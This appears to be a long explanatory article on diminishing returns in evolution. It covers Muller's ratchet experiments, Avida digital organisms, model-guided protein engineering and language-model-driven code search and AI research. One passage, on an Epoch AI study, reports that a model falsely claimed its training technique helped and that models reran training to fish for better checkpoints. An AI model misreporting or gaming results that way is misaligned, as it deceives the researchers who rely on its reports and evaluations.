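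Bacteria copy their DNA much more accurately than RNA viruses copy their genomes, so the ratchet should turn more slowly in bacteria. Andersson and Hughes tested this in 1996 by repeatedly passing 444 lineages of *Salmonella* through single cells. After about 1,700 generations, only about 1% of the lineages grew noticeably more slowly, and none grew faster. Some had lost the ability to make an amino acid they needed. *E. coli* in nature has mostly kept that ability, although it depends on 59 essential genes, according to *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*. Single-cell bottlenecks evidently allow losses that natural conditions usually prevent.

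Kibota and Lynch ran a longer test on *E. coli*, also published in 1996, with 50 lineages and 300 single-cell transfers. From the fall in fitness, they estimated that U is at least 0.0002, or one harmful mutation in every 5,000 cell divisions. The true value could be higher, because many mutations with very small effects could produce the same average decline as fewer mutations with larger effects. Sniegowski used their estimate to calculate U for two strains with broken repair genes, getting 0.02 for a strain with 100 times the normal mutation rate and 0.9 for one with 4,500 times the normal rate.

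### Meltdown in yeast

Falling fitness can also shrink a population, which makes the next click of the ratchet more likely. Biologists call this feedback mutational meltdown, and in theory it ends in extinction. Zeyl and colleagues looked for it in yeast in 2001. They founded 12 populations from a normal strain and 12 from a strain that mutated about 100 times as fast. They diluted each population by a fixed amount every day, which kept the effective size near 250. Because the dilution was fixed, a population that grew more slowly started the next day with fewer cells.

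After 175 transfers, or about 2,900 generations, two populations had died out, both from the strain with the higher mutation rate. One died out straight after a large drop in fitness. The team revived samples frozen before and after that drop. Populations founded from the later sample consistently died out, while those founded from the earlier one did not, so the cause was inherited and not a laboratory accident.

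The normal yeast became fitter on average, even at an effective population size of about 250. Whether a small population loses fitness therefore depends on its mutation rate as well as its size. Helpful mutations, which the standard model of the ratchet omits, can also outweigh harmful ones.

### Where the decline stops

As a declining population accumulates genetic damage, a larger proportion of its new mutations are helpful, because there is more to repair. If that proportion stayed the same, the population would keep declining. A second mutation may compensate for an earlier one without reversing it, for instance by stabilising a protein that the first made unstable. These repairs become more available as damage builds up, until the fitness gains from them match the losses.

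In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) tested this with φX174, a DNA phage. They treated it with a mutagen before every transfer and founded each new culture from 3, 10, 30 or 100 plaques. Some populations started from a well-adapted phage and others from badly damaged ones. If each population size has its own balance point, populations should approach it from both higher and lower fitness.

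After 90 transfers through bottlenecks of 3 or 10, all six populations that started from the well-adapted phage had lost fitness. Of the four that started from damaged phages, one had gained fitness, two had hardly changed and one had declined slightly. At bottlenecks of 30 and 100, five of six populations ended up fitter than their well-adapted ancestor. Three copies of the fittest of these then went through another 55 transfers at a wider bottleneck of 250, and none changed significantly.

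To find out why the decline stopped, Silander and colleagues measured the effects of new mutations in three high-fitness and three low-fitness phage stocks. They estimated that none of the mutations in the high-fitness stocks were helpful, compared with 16% in the low-fitness ones. The average effect size did not differ significantly between the two groups, although their fitness differed about 300-fold. In a separate simulation, about 18% of mutations had to be helpful for fitness to hold steady at a bottleneck of three, close to the measured 16%. That agreement is the best evidence for a balance, because only four populations started from damaged phages and most of those barely changed in fitness. However, in one of the three low-fitness stocks, the estimated share of helpful mutations was also not significantly different from zero.

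The evidence for an upper plateau is weaker. Silander and colleagues wrote that fitness in a constant environment reliably levels off. But the three copies with the widest bottleneck evolved for only 275 generations after the main experiment, and the LTEE's apparent early plateau did not last. The lower plateau in the small populations does not depend on their claim.

Harmful mutations may also do less damage in an already damaged genome, so each click of the ratchet would reduce fitness less. Burch and Chao found this pattern in the virus φ6 in 2004. Silander and colleagues did not see it in φX174, and they suggest that compensatory mutations could create the same pattern, because an unfit virus acquires some repairs along with the new damage.

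### A balance between damage and repair

Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011), in *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, worked out how many helpful mutations a population needs to hold its fitness steady. In their model, helpful and harmful mutations have effects of the same size. A population with too few helpful mutations loses fitness, which creates opportunities for new ones to repair the damage. A population with too many gains fitness and uses some of them up. Fitness therefore moves towards a balance from either side, and they argue that this balance exists for any population size and mutation rate.

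The required share depends strongly on population size. By their formula, fewer than one mutation in a billion would have to be helpful in the earlier example of 100 million individuals, with U at 0.1 and s at 0.01. With only 1,000 individuals and U raised to 1.1, the share is about a quarter, which a population could probably reach only after its genome had become badly damaged.

The model assumes that every individual competes with every other. If individuals compete only with their neighbours, each neighbourhood behaves somewhat like a small population. According to *Rare beneficial mutations cannot halt Muller's ratchet in spatial populations* (2018), the ratchet then keeps turning whatever the population's size if the harmful mutation rate exceeds a critical value, even when a few mutations are helpful.

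Even without repairs, the ratchet can slow because a genome has a limited number of positions to damage. *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* describes a model in which each click leaves fewer intact positions. Fewer new harmful mutations then arise in the best class, so that class grows and is less likely to disappear. In the simulations, the ratchet turned quickly at first but hardly at all during the last 50,000 generations.

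### Damaged viruses that survive

Lázaro, Escarmís and colleagues (2003), in *Resistance of virus to extinction on bottleneck passages*, took several low-fitness clones of foot-and-mouth disease virus through 50 single-plaque transfers. Fitness fluctuated instead of declining steadily as they had expected, and the fluctuations grew larger as fitness fell. The clones resisted extinction because they kept partly recovering.

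In *Repeated Bottleneck Transfers Can Lead to Non-cytocidal Forms of a Cytopathic Virus* (2008), Escarmís, Lázaro and colleagues report that clones put through a far longer series of transfers stopped forming plaques. This happened at some point between transfers 190 and 409, and amounted to at least a 140-fold loss of infectivity compared with the original clone. The virus no longer killed its host cells in the usual way, but it still copied its RNA and established a lasting infection. Someone counting only plaques would have thought it was extinct. High doses of mutagen, by contrast, drive the same virus extinct fairly easily.

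When bottlenecked viruses grow back into large populations, most regain fitness quickly. In foot-and-mouth disease virus, recovery comes mainly from new mutations elsewhere in the genome and very rarely from exact reversals, according to *Molecular Basis for a Lack of Correlation between Viral Fitness and Cell*. The ratchet can therefore be irreversible for individual mutations even when fitness recovers.

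Population size also affects how recovery proceeds. In 1999, Burch and Chao let a damaged φ6 clone evolve with bottlenecks of between 10 and 10,000 particles. Populations with wide bottlenecks recovered in large, rapid steps, while those with narrow ones recovered through a series of small improvements. Mutations with large benefits are rare, so a small population seldom produces one and recovers through more common mutations with smaller benefits. Gene exchange also helps. φ6 carries its genes on three separate pieces of RNA, and when two phages infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit undamaged pieces from both. Singhal and colleagues report that such exchanges reversed the ratchet.

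However, Novella describes bottlenecked viruses whose fitness stayed flat long after their populations had grown again. Just two or three mutations could cause this delay. These viruses accumulated as many mutations as the others during recovery, so Novella infers that their helpful mutations brought smaller benefits. A period at very small size can therefore reduce a lineage's capacity to improve as well as its current fitness.

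### Why the LTEE escapes the ratchet

The LTEE also puts its bacteria through a bottleneck every day, but about 5 million cells pass through it. With Kibota and Lynch's U of 0.0002 and harmful mutations that each cut fitness by 1%, about 4.9 million of those cells would be in the best class. If each mutation cut fitness by only 0.1%, the class would still have about 4.1 million cells, and n₀ × s would be about 4,100. Chance would practically never eliminate a class of that size.

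Much less harmful mutations can still accumulate, but at this U the ratchet would click often only if each one lowered fitness by about 0.004% or less. Such mutations arise about twice per lineage every 10,000 generations and can't accumulate faster than that, so they would lower fitness by at most 0.008% over that time. Mean fitness in the LTEE rose by 2.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000, more than 300 times as much. Even if the true U were ten times the minimum estimate, the loss would still be far too small to explain why fitness gains slowed.

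The margin is much narrower for hypermutators. If U is 0.02 and each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.1%, the formula gives an expected 0.01 cells in the best class, so slightly harmful mutations can accumulate even in a population of 5 million. They have accumulated in the LTEE's hypermutators, whose genomes are decaying, but the fitness of these populations has still risen.

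## Digital organisms: evolution with a complete record

Biologists have to reconstruct most of what happened in a flask from frozen samples. A lineage that died out between two samples may leave no trace, and every measurement of fitness has an error. Digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, avoid both problems because the software can log every birth. They also breed far faster than bacteria. One experiment ran for a million generations, which would take the LTEE about 412 years. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued in 1992 that digital organisms are also worth studying because life on Earth is a single example of evolution, and anyone looking for general rules needs an artificial one to compare it with.

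### How Avida works

Most of this research uses Avida, a platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. The ecologist Tom Ray had already used a system called Tierra to show that self-copying programs can evolve. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls wanting an experimental system comparable to Lenski's *E. coli*.

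An Avida organism has a genome made of simple instructions, which it runs on its own simulated processor. Some of these instructions copy the genome, one instruction at a time, with random errors at a rate the researcher sets. The offspring takes a place in a world of limited size, usually by replacing another organism, so organisms that copy themselves faster spread.

A program can reproduce faster by copying itself in fewer steps or by earning extra processor time. It earns time by reading in 32-digit binary numbers, combining them and outputting a result that is correct in all 32 digits for a rewarded logic task. The only logic operation among the 26 available instructions is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so programs have to build every other task from it. The hardest task in the standard set is EQU, which marks the positions where two numbers have the same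 digit and takes at least five NAND operations.

Fitness is a program's running speed divided by the number of steps it needs to make a copy, and the computer calculates it exactly. A mutation that produced EQU under the standard rewards and changed nothing else would raise fitness 32-fold, whereas the largest known benefit from a single mutation in the LTEE is about 13%.

Researchers decide in advance which tasks are rewarded with processor time and how much each earns, and nothing in nature corresponds to that list. But they don't decide what each mutation does, because that depends on the rest of the program. Organisms can also evolve abilities that nobody rewarded directly. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a population that evolved a way to count steps, an ability that helped fitness only indirectly.

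### The ancestry of a complex function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida's complete record to trace how EQU evolves. They started 50 populations of 3,600 organisms from a program that could copy itself but perform no tasks. Organisms earned extra processor time by performing any of nine tasks. The simplest doubled an organism's speed, and EQU increased it 32-fold. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of the populations had evolved EQU.

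In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, although these populations produced more genomes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The simpler tasks mattered because selection preserved the code for them, and organisms later reused parts of that code. But no particular simpler task was essential, since 34% of populations still evolved EQU when the team withdrew the reward for one or two of these tasks at a time, in 36 combinations.

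The team followed one successful lineage in detail. EQU appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a birth at which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU more than halved fitness by destroying the ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever had that genome. When the team reversed this mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the new ability disappeared. The same test showed that EQU had depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier in three of the 23 populations. In these cases, the team directly observed a population crossing a valley in the fitness landscape, which biologists can rarely do in bacteria.

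The researchers rewarded useful intermediate tasks, and one could object that this made success likely. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, because it holds that complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. Citrate use in the LTEE also built on a mutation that had already been useful for something else.

### Where fitness levels off and where it doesn't

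Wiser tested whether Avida populations follow the LTEE's fitness curve. He ran 20 populations in each of three environments and fitted each environment's average fitness with the same two formulas, the power law, which has no ceiling, and the hyperbola, which has one.

| Environment | What earns processor time | Generations | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Task | Nothing, so only faster copying helps | 1,000,000 | Power law |
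| Logic-9 | Nine tasks, worth 2-fold to 32-fold | 200,000 | Hyperbola |
| Logic-77 | 77 tasks, worth 2-fold each | 200,000 | Power law |

Fitness plateaus in Logic-9 because there are only nine tasks. Performing all nine raises an organism's fitness 2²⁵-fold, or about 34 million-fold, and 16 of the 20 populations had reached roughly that level by the end. Once a population reached it, only small gains in copying speed remained. In Logic-77, at least 19 of the 20 populations must still have had room to improve, since they were less fit than the best one.

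The No Task result is the closest match to the LTEE. There were no large rewards, and fitness rose by about 320% over the million generations. On average, fitness was higher at the end than two-thirds of the way through, although it fell slightly in some populations. Wiser's explanation for these declines is that a population is nearly uniform just after a helpful mutation spreads, and its average fitness then falls as new harmful mutations accumulate, until selection balances them.

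Wiser concluded that power-law improvement may be a general feature of evolving systems, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the two logic environments, he fitted the curves to the logarithm of fitness, which in effect counts doublings. Under the LTEE's power law, a tenfold increase in generations multiplies W by about 1.24. If it instead multiplied the number of doublings by 1.24, a population with 20 doublings would reach 24.8, a further 28-fold rise in fitness. Logic-77 populations therefore slow down much less than the bacteria do. The power law also predicted later fitness less accurately than it did in the LTEE. When Wiser fitted both curves to the first 40% of the No Task data, the power law overestimated later fitness about as much as the hyperbola underestimated it.

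### Ceilings that later generations broke

In *The Boundedness Illusion* (2018), Wiser, Dolson and colleagues tested predicted ceilings by running the experiment for longer. They let ten populations evolve for 200,000 generations with 77 rewarded tasks, each of which could now earn a doubling up to ten times. They fitted both curves to the logarithm of each population's fitness. The hyperbola fitted better in all ten, which suggested that every population was approaching a limit. They then took the most common genome from each population, founded ten new populations from it, and let all 100 evolve for another 200,000 generations.

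Seventeen of the 100 continuations, from five of the ten original populations, passed their ceilings. None should have if the ceilings were real. In the most extreme case, the hyperbola gave a maximum of 48.5 doublings. That population had spent more than 100,000 generations at nearly constant fitness, yet six of its ten continuations passed the ceiling. The best reached 73 doublings, a fitness about 24 million times the supposed maximum. One continuation's fitness rose more than a million-fold almost at once, but several that improved more slowly eventually overtook it.

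Wiser and colleagues attribute the false ceilings to how fitness rises in Avida. Gaining a new task at least doubles fitness, so the curve jumps and then looks flat while smaller improvements continue. One line that looks flat on their graph actually rises by more than 35%, about half of what the LTEE bacteria gained in 50,000 generations. A curve fitted during a long gap between jumps will predict a limit that is too low.

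The other 83 populations stayed below their predicted ceilings, but this doesn't confirm the ceilings, because a ceiling must hold for all future generations. The ten original populations also shared an ancestor and an environment, yet their predicted maximums ranged from 47 to 97 doublings. Wiser and colleagues argue that at most one of these could be the true limit, since a chain of viable organisms connects every population to every other. But such a chain may be too improbable for a population ever to follow. The errors also went both ways, since even the hyperbola overestimated how much fitness would rise in the second period for five of the ten founders.

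The study therefore discredits the specific ceilings and the method of estimating them from an early curve, but it doesn't show that fitness has no limit. Wiser and colleagues accept that a finite set of possible programs in a fixed environment must include a best one, but argue that it can be too far away to matter. The rewards alone allow up to 770 doublings in theory (77 tasks, ten times each), while the fittest continuation had about 75. In Logic-9, most populations reached the corresponding maximum of 25.

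Wiser's two Avida studies also seem to disagree, since the power law fitted Logic-77 in the first and the hyperbola did in the second. The studies used different reward rules, and the first fitted an average of 20 populations while the second fitted each population separately. Single populations improve in jumps at unpredictable times, but averaging many of them produces a smooth, steadily rising curve. The average can therefore keep rising while individual lineages stall for very long periods, as Ara+1 nearly did in the LTEE.

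### Parasites that remember

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) asked whether parasites could push organisms towards complex tasks when simple tasks were worth just as much. Their digital hosts had to perform at least one of nine tasks to obtain food. A parasite could infect any host that shared one of its tasks, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

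The complex task EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. An arms race can't fully explain this, because any parasite that performs EQU can still infect a host that performs it, and hosts could have alternated between two easy tasks instead.

Zaman and colleagues found that the parasites prevented this escape. Most hosts performed a single task, but individual parasites often performed four or five, including ones that hosts had given up. A host could escape only by evolving a task that few parasites performed, and those tasks were mostly harder. To test this explanation, the team repeatedly picked one resistant host, then one parasite able to infect it, which removed the variety that preserved the old abilities. Hosts then became no more complex than those that evolved without parasites.

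The full effect also depended on the parasites evolving in response to the hosts. When the team kept the mix of parasites fixed, or replayed the changes recorded in an earlier run, hosts became more complex than they did alone but less complex than with parasites that were free to evolve. Coevolved hosts could also change again more readily. Mutations that swapped one task for another were more than ten times as common in their genomes.

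Even so, complexity levelled off, though at a higher level than without parasites. Hosts that started with EQU, the most complex task available, at first escaped the parasites by switching to simpler tasks. Their average complexity then settled at about the same level as in populations that had started with the simplest task. When the team removed the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts lost part of the complexity they had gained.

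### Why artificial life tends to stall

Wiser and colleagues note that computational systems often change quickly and then stagnate, and that many researchers regard fitness in them as inherently limited. Some of this stagnation may be the illusion they describe, but in Logic-9 the supply of large improvements did run out. Researchers who study open-ended evolution try to build systems that keep producing novelty, complexity or diversity, and they disagree about what existing systems lack.

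One candidate is feedback. Living things become food, enemies and surroundings for one another, so they keep changing what it takes to succeed. Organisms in a fixed environment just work through the opportunities the programmer supplied. Zaman and colleagues' parasites supply some of this feedback, but only within a fixed list of nine tasks. Another candidate is the number of independent ways organisms can vary. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* presents a model in which selection can, in principle, increase that number without limit. Other researchers look for major transitions that open up new possibilities, such as single cells combining into larger bodies.

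*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) argues more generally that evolution is bounded when the abilities to pass on, retain or modify traits are weak or absent, and unbounded when they are present and the environment allows exploration. Avida's programs already inherit and vary reliably, so on this account their environment is more likely to be what limits their evolution.

Some systems may have escaped stagnation. Mark Bedau and colleagues devised a test that puts a system in the most open-ended class if new adaptations keep appearing while both its diversity and its average adaptive activity grow without limit. Channon applied the test to a system called Geb and reported unbounded dynamics in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. But any such test uses a finite run. If the run ends during a long pause, an open-ended system will look limited. The run can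 also end before a distant limit starts to matter, so a limited system may look open-ended.

Newer designs also remove the hand-written ancestor. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a grid of 524,288 programs that begin as random bytes, so self-copying itself has to evolve. The researchers still chose the tasks, which differ across the grid's 32 regions, and success at a task makes a program more likely to interact with others.

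### Digital and bacterial results compared

Avida and the LTEE both show that early data can suggest a ceiling that later generations exceed, and that improvement can continue for a very long time in a constant environment. They also show that a lineage's history affects which abilities it can evolve, and that an evolving opponent can lead to new ones. Mutations in Avida, like those in the bacteria, occur regardless of whether they help, so the results provide little evidence about software whose changes a language model proposes.

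Avida and the LTEE differ most clearly in the size of their fitness steps. The LTEE bacteria gained only one entirely new food source, citrate, whereas big new rewards dominate the fitness curves in Avida's task environments. Mutation supply also differs. The ancestor in the 2003 Avida experiment had 0.225 mutations per copy, about 450 times the LTEE ancestor's rate of point mutations, but a population of only 3,600 organisms produced about 810 mutations per generation, compared with about 250,000 in the last doubling of the day in an LTEE flask. Waiting for a rare mutation therefore probably matters more in Avida, and competition between helpful mutations probably matters less, which would make its fitness curves more jagged.

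Researchers who want to vary the LTEE's conditions can simulate the experiment. In August 2025, a team led by Devin Lake in Lenski's laboratory released STEPS, the Serially Transferred Evolving Population Simulator. According to Michigan State University, users can change inputs such as the mutation rate and the daily dilution to see how they affect the pace of evolution.

Lake had also worked on an earlier study that checked simulations of this kind against real bacteria. Theory predicted that fitness would rise fastest with about 8-fold dilutions. In the simulations, described on the LTEE website, this prediction held only when helpful mutations were rare. When they were common enough to compete with one another, fitness rose faster with harsher dilutions. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues then grew 48 *E. coli* populations for 150 days, using four dilutions. The bacteria adapted sooner and gained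 more fitness with 100-fold and 1,000-fold dilutions than with 8-fold ones, as the simulations with common helpful mutations had predicted. The 2-fold treatment didn't fit the simulations' assumptions, because such mild dilution changed which traits selection favoured.

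## Searches that propose their own changes: does foresight escape diminishing returns?

In both flasks and Avida, mutations arise whether or not they will help. Engineers can instead use a model to predict which changes are worth trying, which is called directed variation. Whether this avoids diminishing returns depends on what causes them. Part of the slowdown may come from searching blindly, because far more mutations harm than help, a lineage gains mutations one at a time, and asexual lineages can't combine their gains. The rest may come from having fewer improvements left to find, which foresight won't necessarily change.

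Suppose 100 of the 10,000 possible changes to a program would improve it, and each works only once. A blind search needs about 100 trials to find the first improvement. Once 90 are in use, it needs about 1,000 trials to find the next. Now suppose a model makes each trial 50 times as likely to succeed. The first improvement takes about 2 trials and the ninety-first about 20. The search is faster, but it still slows tenfold and ends after 100 improvements. A perfect predictor would find an improvement in every trial without slowing down, then stop after the hundredth.

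### How well selection sorts what it has

Evolution produces variants and sorts them, and natural selection may already do the sorting well. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treated selection as a learning process and asked how efficiently it gains information. They started from a 1961 result by the geneticist Motoo Kimura about what is lost when a variant spreads gradually.

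When one of the 5 million cells starting a day in the LTEE has a beneficial mutation, the population grows more slowly while the mutation spreads than it would if every cell had carried it from the start. By the time the mutation has fixed, the population's total growth is lower by a factor of 5 million, a loss of ln(5,000,000), or about 15.4, on a logarithmic scale. *Fruit of Preterition*, an introduction to this theory, gives the general rule that fixing a mutation with a starting frequency of p₀ causes a loss of −ln p₀. The size of the benefit doesn't affect the total loss, because a stronger mutation causes a larger loss per generation but spreads in fewer generations. Kimura showed that the loss is proportional to the information the population gains about its environment.

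McGee and colleagues found that Kimura's model didn't fit selection experiments with *E. coli*. They replaced its measure with regret, a term from learning theory, which compares the lineage's growth with that of a fixed mix of types facing the same sequence of environments. They proved that the information gained can't exceed the regret, even when environments change arbitrarily, and confirmed this limit experimentally. They also showed that selection is "an asymptotically optimal algorithm" for the basic problem that evolving populations face, meaning that no other method would do better at it in the long run.

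This is a good reason not to treat natural selection as a crude learner that any cleverer one would beat. But the benchmark is a mix of types, so the result concerns how well selection sorts variants, not where they come from. It also leaves room for faster sharing. Programmers can copy a proven change into every program at once, whereas even a strongly helpful mutation takes weeks to spread through an LTEE flask. Directed search can therefore gain from better proposals and faster sharing, though neither increases the supply of possible improvements.

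### Model-guided protein evolution

Protein engineers have compared blind and guided search on the same fitness landscapes. In conventional directed evolution, they make many mutants of a protein, measure them, keep the best one and mutate it again. On a rugged landscape, this can get stuck on a low peak.

The review *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* describes a test on a protein called GB1. The researchers had data on variants at four strongly interacting positions, which have 160,000 possible combinations of the 20 amino acids. A model trained on measured variants predicted the fitness of variants with several mutations. Its choices beat a greedy walk that made one mutation at a time, because the model could jump past low peaks. That advantage should shrink on a smooth fitness landscape, where a step-by-step climb has few places to get stuck.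 Engineers still lack good ways to judge in advance how rugged a landscape is.

*Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (2025) tested this approach in the laboratory. The experiment varied five interacting positions in an enzyme, which allow 3.2 million combinations. In each round, a model chose the next mutants using the measurements so far and the uncertainty in its own predictions. Three rounds raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%, in a reaction the enzyme doesn't perform in nature. The evidence that conventional directed evolution would have done worse comes from simulations on existing datasets, not from a parallel laboratory run. Because a yield can't exceed 100%, a better model could have added at most 7 percentage points.

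*Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* describes another problem with guided search. If engineers test only the mutants predicted to perform best, the results are too alike to train a good model for the next round. In simulations on 20 proteins, the paper's method, FolDE, found 23% more of the top 10% of mutants than the best alternative. Most of that gain came from supplementing the scarce measurements with a protein language model's estimates of how natural each sequence looked. Making each batch more varied had little effect.

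These results distinguish the highest possible fitness from the fitness at which a search gets stuck, which can be far lower. Foresight raises the second but not the first, because the best of GB1's 160,000 variants is the same whichever method searches for it.

### Language models as a source of mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies directed variation to computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores each version, and the better programs go into the next round. Selection works much as it does in a laboratory evolution experiment, but the mutations come from a model with extensive knowledge of code and mathematics.

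Such a system can also pool improvements from different lineages, which the LTEE's bacteria can't do because they reproduce asexually. A language model can read two programs and write a third that combines their improvements. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same kind, tested how much this helps by switching off parts of the system. The task was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible.

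With 26 circles, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score. In another comparison, no version beat AlphaEvolve without showing the model other programs as "inspirations", and some versions beat it using inspirations alone. The pattern of migration between separate subpopulations also affected the results. Pooling therefore helped even though the same language model proposed changes throughout.

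CodeEvolve's best scores suggest where that help runs out.

| Task | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B | CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle (higher is better) | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons (lower is better) | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |

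For circles in a square, all the scores are within 0.06% of one another, whichever model proposed the changes. A third system, ThetaEvolve, used a model with only 8 billion parameters and also reached 2.63598 with 26 circles. The most likely explanation is that these programs are at or very near the best possible packing of 26 circles. The choice of model still made a difference on the hexagon task, where the smaller model ended about 2% behind.

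### Stalls that a better proposer can end

A flat curve can also mean that the proposer has stopped generating useful changes while improvements remain possible. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested this with DeepEvolve, which looks up outside research before it proposes changes. DeepEvolve's best scores rose in sudden jumps, as fitness does in Avida, so a flat stretch was a poor predictor of later progress.

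On a molecular prediction task, the system without outside research improved the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and never beat that. With research, it reached 0.815 by the fifth generation. On a circle-packing task, scored differently from CodeEvolve's, it reached 2.735 after ten generations without research and 2.981 after four with it. The system stalled early because it was limited to the information already in the language model, and it improved again when given new information.

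*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post about an idea from the researcher Tom Cunningham, generalises this. An AI model quickly finds the improvements that are easy for it, and its gains then shrink until a stronger model can find harder ones. A second copy of the same agent adds less than a second person would, because both copies look for the same improvements.

One of its examples is an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had an agent spend two days improving code that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. This success rate of about 3% isn't comparable to the 6.8% of random insertions that helped the ancestor of the LTEE population Ara+2. The bacteria were new to their medium, while Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, and random edits to a working program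 would mostly break it.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By early 2026, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Researchers then gave six AI models the 78th record as a starting point and budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Newer models kept finding speedups, but their total gain grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget produced a similar gain. Opus 4.8 ended about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

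The human contestants' returns diminished less. They worked about 16 hours for each 1% gain, and that figure stayed roughly constant while training speed doubled. The figure is very uncertain because it rests on a few interviews and on an AI model's estimates of working time. Contestants said that ideas were getting harder to find while their tools and intuitions improved, so the rate may have stayed constant because these two trends offset each other.

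Noise makes such curves harder to read. A record of the best score so far never falls, so noise can raise it even if nothing has improved. If each measurement has a random error of 1%, the best of 100 useless changes will look about 2.5% better than the original. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when the researchers measured the models' programs again.

A stronger model can also help people make progress faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and it measured how fast people made progress, not where that progress would level off.

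### AI research that improves AI

Speeding up a program with a clear score is easier than inventing a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people that neither model had seen.

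GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The technique seemed to copy earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

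Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO did better but still fell short of the original. So the models had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. The test covers only one invention, but the result fits the observation in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents make most of their measured progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

Progress at a whole laboratory looks quite different. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI developer Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier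 pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively put AI's share of it at about 80%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

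A curve can bend upwards, unlike the LTEE's, without improvements becoming easier to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of progress in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips had kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI assistance may work in the same way at Anthropic, by adding research effort faster than improvements get harder to find.

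### Speed, exponent and ceiling

An equation associated with Charles Jones, one of the economists behind that study, helps to separate these effects:

dA/dt = R·A / A^β

Here A is the level of a technology, R is the research effort and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If R is constant and A starts at 1, the solution is

A = (1 + βRt)^(1/β)

This has the same form as the LTEE's power law, with β in place of 2g. The g of 5.2 fitted to the bacteria corresponds to a β of 10.4.

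A proposer that finds improvements r times as often multiplies R by r. Like a higher mutation rate in the LTEE, this moves the search along the same curve faster without changing the exponent. The METR pilot's 1.8-fold speed-up and CodeEvolve's need for fewer evaluations are at least consistent with this, and so is the protein work, as long as the search doesn't get stuck.

Foresight would change the exponent if it lowered β, for instance by making available improvements that a blind search could never reach. The GB1 and DeepEvolve results suggest this is possible, but three rounds or ten generations are far too few to measure an exponent. The LTEE needed tens of thousands of generations to distinguish a power law from a hyperbola.

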